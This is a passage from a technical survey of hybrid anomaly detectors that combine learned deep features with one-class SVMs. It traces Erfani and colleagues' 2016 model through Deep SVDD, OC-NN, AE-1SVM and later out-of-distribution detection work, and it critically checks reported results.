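The learned features made the detector worse on four of the five datasets, including the two with the most features, where they should have helped most. This does not refute the 2016 paper, because Nguyen and Vien used an autoencoder instead of a DBN. They also stopped training it after as many passes through the data as their own method needed, which they blame for the decline. Still, the result shows that a hybrid can easily lose information the detector needs.

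The test times support Erfani's group on one point, that the hybrid's speed advantage depends on the linear kernel. This hybrid had an RBF kernel, and it was 12 to 40 times slower than the robust autoencoder on the three largest datasets.

### Three times faster, and a thousand times

Erfani and colleagues report that the hybrid model performs comparably to a deep autoencoder, while training 3 times faster and testing 1,000 times faster. These claims come from the paper's abstract and highlights, which include no AUCs, dataset names or layer sizes. The comparable performance is hard to interpret without knowing what the anomalies were. The same team used uniform random anomalies in *R1SVM* and *R1STM*, and if it did so here too, matching the autoencoder would mean little.

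The threefold speedup in training is plausible. The team's 2015 autoencoder needed fine-tuning after its layer-by-layer training. A DBN can skip the fine-tuning, and training the linear SVM adds little time. If fine-tuning takes about twice as long as layer-by-layer training, skipping it makes training about three times as fast.

The thousandfold gain in testing is much harder to explain. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the record, and a decoder of about the same size, which reproduces it. The hybrid model needs only the encoder and one inner product. Suppose a record has 561 features and the network reduces them to 200 and then to 50. The encoder takes 561 × 200 + 200 × 50 = 122,200 multiplications, the whole autoencoder takes 244,400, and the linear SVM takes 50. The hybrid model is then about twice as fast as the autoencoder.

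If the timing started only after the features were ready, the comparison would be 244,400 multiplications against 50, a factor of nearly 5,000. The reported factor of 1,000 fits this reading far better than one in which the timing included the network, although a much larger autoencoder or a slow implementation could also have contributed. The abstract doesn't make clear which steps the team timed. The test times in *R1SVM* raise the same suspicion because they hardly depended on the number of features. In real use, every new record must pass through the network before the SVM can score it, so with networks of similar size, a user should expect a factor of about 2.

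### Crowds and network attacks

The team later used the design on surveillance video. In *Deep learning and one-class SVM based anomalous crowd detection* (2019), Yang, Rajasegarar and colleagues, including Erfani and Leckie, looked for people who stand still or loiter in a moving crowd. Their system has two channels, one for the appearance of the scene and one for its foreground. In each, a four-layer denoising autoencoder (one that learns to restore corrupted inputs) feeds a three-layer DBN, which feeds a hyperplane-based one-class SVM. The system then combines the two channels' anomaly scores. The group tested it on a large real-world dataset, MCG, and on two benchmarks, UCSD and Subway. They also measured how lighting affected accuracy, which was sensible because an RBM has no means of identifying lighting as irrelevant. A successor from a partly different group, *An efficient deep neural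 model for detecting crowd anomalies in videos* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2023), kept the denoising autoencoder and the SVM but replaced the DBN with VGG16, a standard image-recognition network.

Tang, McLernon and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach Combining Autoencoder with One-class SVM*, used an autoencoder version of the hybrid model to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. The autoencoder compressed 13 features of each network flow to 2, and the SVM used an RBF kernel. They trained only on legitimate traffic, an easier setting than the unlabelled mixture that Erfani's group assumed. Average accuracy was 99.35%, against 98% for a one-class SVM on the 13 original features.

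Both detectors caught about 98% of the attacks, so nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged flows that were attacks, rose from 96.26% to 99.97%. The second figure is surprisingly high because Tang's group set ν to 0.01, which normally leaves about 1% of the legitimate training flows outside the boundary. A 1% false alarm rate would have limited precision to about 98% on this mix of traffic. The group also describes its false positive rate as "quite high", which is hard to reconcile with 99.97% precision.

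In this case, adding the SVM clearly worked better than relying on the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone. Using the same network, Tang's group tried three error thresholds, and the best accuracy was 58.2%, lower than the roughly 64% they would have scored by calling all traffic legitimate. Some of the attacks imitate legitimate traffic, so the autoencoder reproduced them well, but the SVM could still separate them using the two compressed features.

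Tang's group also reports that the hybrid took 189 seconds to train and 26 seconds to test, compared with 5,110 and 141 seconds for the SVM alone. The hybrid's training time almost certainly leaves out the autoencoder, which went through the data 1,000 times in batches of 10. Even with only 40,000 flows, that would require 4 million weight updates, or about 21,000 per second to finish in 189 seconds.

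## Later deep anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection

As of early 2024, one citation index listed 791 papers citing the 2016 paper. Newer counts could mistakenly include citations of *Deep anomaly detection* (Suresh, Jayasakthi Velmurugan and colleagues, 2024), which is by a different group but has a subtitle nearly identical to the 2016 title.

Later researchers mostly cite the 2016 paper as an example of a type of method. In their 2019 survey, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Chalapathy and Chawla added hybrid models and one-class neural networks to the usual classification of methods, citing Erfani's group for the first and their own work for the second. They wrote that hybrid models lack a training objective designed for anomaly detection, and they presented one-class neural networks as the remedy.

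### The objection to separate training

The 2016 design trains the deep belief network before the SVM, so the SVM's objective can't influence the features. Suppose 50 of a machine's sensors track its workload and one detects the faint vibration of a worn bearing. A network that compresses the 51 readings to ten features will probably keep the workload and drop the vibration, which the SVM then can't recover. Chalapathy and colleagues called the hybrid approach suboptimal for this reason.

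The objection is plausible, but joint training doesn't fully resolve it. Without labels, there is no way to train a model to pick out the features that reveal anomalies. A one-class objective can only favour features that vary little among the training records, on the assumption that anomalies will differ in them. That would work for the vibration sensor, but not for an anomaly that shows up only in a feature that normally varies a lot.

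### Deep SVDD and OC-NN

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a network directly on a version of the SVDD objective. Ordinary SVDD fixes the feature map and looks for the best sphere. Their method, Deep SVDD, fixes the centre c of the sphere and looks for the best feature map:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Here φ(x; W) is the network's output for record x, W contains all the network's weights, Wₗ contains those of layer l, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Training pulls the outputs for all records towards c. A new record's anomaly score is the squared distance between its output and c. A second version also learns a radius R and penalises only records whose outputs are farther than R from c. As in the one-class SVM, ν limits the share of such records.

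Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). Each set has ten classes. They trained on one class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. Averaged over the ten classes, Deep SVDD had an AUC of 0.948 on MNIST, against 0.913 for a kernel one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10 both averaged 0.648. The test setup gave the SVM a small advantage, because Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using some of the test images.

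The one-class neural network (OC-NN) of Chalapathy and colleagues keeps the hyperplane instead of the sphere. It is the one-class SVM objective with a trainable layer g(Vx) in place of the fixed feature map:

minimise ½‖w‖² + ½‖V‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, r − w·g(Vxᵢ)) − r

V holds the layer's weights, g is its activation function, and r has the same role as ρ. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds r fixed and adjusts w and V by gradient descent. The second holds the weights fixed and sets r to the value that a fraction ν of the scores fall below. For example, with scores of 1 to 9 and ν = 0.33, the best r is 3.

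OC-NN did worse than its reputation suggests. On CIFAR-10 its average AUC was 0.612, compared with 0.654 for a kernel one-class SVM. A robust autoencoder, which the same three authors had proposed a year earlier, beat OC-NN on all 20 classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Its average AUC on MNIST was 0.992, compared with 0.924 for OC-NN.

Neither group compared its network with a hybrid, so neither tested the objection to separate training. Both also kept part of the hybrid method, first training an autoencoder and then starting from its encoder. Ruff and colleagues cited the 2016 paper among the "mixed" approaches they wanted to improve on, and as a precedent for parts of their evaluation, such as reducing the number of dimensions before applying the kernel methods. The paper's documented influence is therefore more on their experiments than on their detector, which is based on SVDD.

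### AE-1SVM joins the two Melbourne ideas

Nguyen and Vien did make the comparison. Their AE-1SVM passes each record through an autoencoder's encoder, computes random Fourier features of the result, and trains a linear one-class SVM on those. It therefore has learned features, as in the 2016 model, and random cosines in place of a kernel, as in R1SVM. All the trainable parts learn together:

minimise α L(x, x̄) + ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − w·z(hᵢ))

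L is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, α sets its weight, hᵢ is the encoder's output for record i, and z computes the random features. The random directions stay fixed, but the encoder can learn representations that suit the SVM.

The table compares AE-1SVM with the earlier hybrid baseline, which used the same autoencoder, and with isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to isolate. The AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against the share of anomalies caught. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of records that are anomalies, which is 0.009 for ForestCover.

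| Dataset | AUC, hybrid | AUC, AE-1SVM | AUC, isolation forest | AUPRC, hybrid | AUPRC, AE-1SVM | AUPRC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForestCover | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Shuttle | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| USPS digits | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| MNIST digits | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

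AE-1SVM beat the hybrid on every dataset by both measures. It was also much faster at test time on the three largest datasets, taking 0.7 seconds on ForestCover, where the hybrid took 80. Nguyen and Vien also write that it was more accurate than a conventional one-class SVM in all scenarios, but on MNIST this was true only of a convolutional version designed for images, which had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the kernel SVM on raw pixels.

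This is the best direct evidence for the objection, but it has two weaknesses. The hybrid's training was shortened, as described earlier, and the SVM has little weight in the joint objective. Each vector of random features has length 1, so the SVM's part of the objective can never fall below −½, and setting w and ρ to zero always brings it to 0. With α at 1,000 or more, a rise of 0.0005 in the reconstruction error would cancel the largest possible improvement in the SVM's part. The SVM can therefore change the features only where this hardly affects reconstruction, which makes a jump from 0.79 to 0.95 hard to attribute to joint training alone.

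Nguyen and Vien cite both Melbourne papers, and describe the 2016 model as the two-stage approach they set out to improve. They list R1SVM only as one example of a one-class SVM, and credit random features to Rahimi and Recht. AE-1SVM closely resembles R1SVM, but the citations don't show that Nguyen and Vien got the idea from it.

### Collapse

End-to-end training can lead to what Ruff and colleagues call hypersphere collapse, a problem that hybrids avoid. The Deep SVDD objective is lowest when every output equals c, and a network can achieve this without using its input. Suppose the output is a single number and c = 0.8. A final layer with all its weights at zero and a bias of 0.8 outputs 0.8 for every record. The distance term is then zero, but anomalies and normal records get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

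They proved that several common design choices allow the network to give every record the same output. If c is trainable, training can set all the weights to zero and c to the resulting output. If any hidden layer has biases, the network can produce a constant, as in the example. Bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid are also unsafe, because a unit with a very large weight outputs nearly 1 for every record and so acts as a bias. Deep SVDD therefore fixes c at the network's average output before this training starts and uses no biases or bounded activations.

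The deep belief network of 2016 has both biases and sigmoids, so retraining it with the Deep SVDD objective could make it give every record the same output. This doesn't matter in the hybrid, because the features are fixed before the SVM is trained. AE-1SVM is protected by its reconstruction error, which would be very large if the encoder gave every record the same output. OC-NN has less protection, because its objective, as written, doesn't penalise the weights of the encoder that feeds it. The encoder could therefore send every record to the same large vector, and r could grow without limit. Chalapathy and colleagues did use a small weight penalty in their experiments.

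### Hybrids against Deep SVDD

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), a later paper by Ruff's group, extends Deep SVDD to data with a few labels. It also includes a hybrid, an autoencoder followed by a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel. These are the AUCs without labels. The contaminated training sets contain 10% unlabelled anomalies, which is closer to the setting Erfani's group had in mind.

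| Dataset | Kernel SVM, raw data | Hybrid | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| MNIST, contaminated | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.865 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| Fashion-MNIST, contaminated | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.620 | 0.638 | 0.609 |
| CIFAR-10, contaminated | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.586 |
| Arrhythmia (274 features) | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.746 |
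| Cardio (21) | 0.985 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Satellite (36) | 0.951 | 0.686 | 0.798 |
| Satimage-2 (36) | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Shuttle (9) | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.863 |
| Thyroid (6) | 0.983 | 0.912 | 0.720 |

The hybrid beat Deep SVDD on all three image datasets, and each method won on three of the six tabular ones. But Ruff's group deliberately helped the SVMs by choosing their settings on a tenth of the test set. This may have raised the hybrid's scores a lot, so the results may be a weaker reply to the objection than they look. A kernel density estimate, closely related to the one-class SVM, had an AUC of only 0.697 on the same learned features from Fashion-MNIST when its kernel width was chosen without labels. A hybrid that used an isolation forest with default settings lost to Deep SVDD on all three clean image datasets.

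The reply is more convincing when the training data contains anomalies. In that case, even the untuned isolation forest hybrid beat Deep SVDD on all three datasets, by 0.855 to 0.762 on Fashion-MNIST. A likely reason is that Deep SVDD trains its network to pull every training record, including the anomalies, towards the centre.

A kernel SVM on the raw data beat both the hybrid and Deep SVDD on all six tabular datasets. Ruff's group cites the 2016 paper as evidence that hybrids improve on raw features when data have many dimensions, but the group's own results give little support for this. Most of these datasets have few features, though, and the one with 274 features has only 452 records, so the results don't show how the methods perform on the large, high-dimensional data that Erfani's group was concerned with.

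Joint training has a clearer advantage when some labels are available. Deep SAD, from Ruff's group, adds a loss term that pushes known anomalies away from the centre by penalising the inverse of their squared distance. On CIFAR-10, with labelled anomalies from one class making up 5% of the training data, its AUC was 0.779, compared with 0.733 for a hybrid that used the same labels only in its SVM. Deep SAD can use the labels to learn which features matter, while the hybrid learns its features without them.

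### Better features for a simple detector

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, returned to two separate stages but changed the first to self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a task whose answers come from the data itself. In one version, they rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to recognise the angle. In another, they used contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images.

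Contrastive learning is a poor fit for one-class detection because it spreads the training images evenly over a sphere, so any anomaly will have normal neighbours. Sohn and colleagues reduced this effect by training on small batches, of about 32 images, and by treating rotated copies as additional, different images. The normal images then take up less of the sphere. The second stage was an ordinary one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate, and the two did almost equally well. The SVM's results were as follows:

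| Features | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Mean AUC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet photographs | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.890 | 0.869 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.908 | 0.871 |
| Contrastive learning with rotated copies | 0.925 | 0.899 |

Sohn and colleagues compared their score of 0.925 with Deep SVDD's 0.648. The gap exaggerates the benefit of separate stages, because they used a much larger network, ResNet-18. Even their denoising autoencoder reached 0.834 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.638 for the small autoencoder in the 2019 hybrid.

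A fairer test kept the features fixed and changed only the detector. Earlier researchers had used the rotation classifier itself to detect anomalies, expecting it to be less sure of the angle of an unfamiliar image. This gave a mean AUC of 0.831, while a kernel density estimate on the same network's features gave 0.866. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufacturing defects, the same change raised the AUC from 0.710 to 0.835.

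So separate training isn't a handicap in itself. It matters more that the first stage learns useful features, and reconstructing the input seems to be a weak way to learn them from photographs. This supports the 2016 paper's overall design, but not its choice of network. It doesn't support the linear kernel either, since Sohn and colleagues used an RBF kernel, which was practical with about 5,000 training images per CIFAR-10 class.

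Sohn and colleagues attribute the two-stage approach to "an old wisdom" rather than to a particular paper. Their method is similar in design to the 2016 model, but no influence is documented.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Image anomaly detectors built on large pretrained networks now do very well with little training. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) introduces FoundAD, which adds a small trainable projector network to a general-purpose image encoder such as DINOv3. Given only a few normal images of each product, FoundAD had the best results on MVTec and VisA, two sets of industrial defects. It used one model for all products but outperformed rivals that used a separate model for each. Like the 2016 model, it puts a simple component on top of features learned for another purpose, but that component is a projector instead of an SVM.

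Deep one-class training has improved too. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓₚ-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents three variants of a deep detector derived from SVDD. They reached AUCs of 0.977 to 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.962 to 0.972 on CIFAR-100, and had the best average ranks among the methods tested on all three standard benchmarks. But some of these methods train only on normal images, while others also use outliers or synthetic anomalies, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

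Deep SVDD is now mainly a reference point, though researchers still build on it. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) uses it as the example of one-class methods in a review of the field, and groups hybrid methods with graph-based and self-supervised ones. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) introduces a procedure for statistical inference about the records that a trained Deep SVDD or Deep SAD detector has flagged.

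The classical one-class SVM is still used where datasets are modest or hardware is limited. *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists it and SVDD among the main options for small connected devices, especially where normal behaviour is complicated and nonlinear. The same review describes a network intrusion detector that combines a stacked autoencoder with a second network, with reported detection rates above 96% and short response times. The one-class SVM is no longer the leading method on images, but for ordinary tables the 2019 results are a good reason to try a kernel SVM on the raw data before training any network.

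### Out-of-distribution detection

Anomaly detection usually starts with unlabelled records, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually starts with a trained classifier and tests whether a new input resembles the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will give one of those ten labels to a photograph of a truck, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector is meant to flag that none of the ten labels applies. It can use the classifier's labels, features and confidence, which a plain anomaly detector doesn't have.

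Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection overlap. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, the training images all belong to one known class, and the "anomalies" are ordinary images from other classes. This task is closer to OOD detection than to finding a few faulty readings in a mixed set of sensor records.

Erfani and Leckie later worked on OOD detection too, writing *A Dimensionality-Driven Approach for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) with Qizhou Wang and Michael Houle. Because the approach is unsupervised, it is closer to their earlier work than most OOD detection is. The dimensionality in the title is presumably local intrinsic dimensionality, which Erfani and Houle had used with other colleagues in a 2018 paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier).

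Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, which has dimension 2, and about eight times as many in a solid block, which has dimension 3. Training data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A point off that surface has no close neighbours but many at about the same distance, which gives it a high estimated dimension. The estimate can serve as an anomaly score without labels.

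Their later paper, *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), deals with classifiers whose training classes differ greatly in size. A classifier trained on 5,000 cats and 50 lynxes will tend to be unsure about lynxes, so a detector that relies on its confidence alone may mistake them for an unknown class. The 2025 method also uses relations between samples. ML Anthology's page on Erfani lists Nimeshika Udayangani and Hadi Mohaghegh Dolatabadi as co-authors.

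The same difficulty arises for a one-class SVM when unlabelled data contain rare but legitimate records, because the SVM may leave a small normal group outside its boundary. However, the documented connection between the OOD papers and the one-class detectors is that Erfani and Leckie worked on both.
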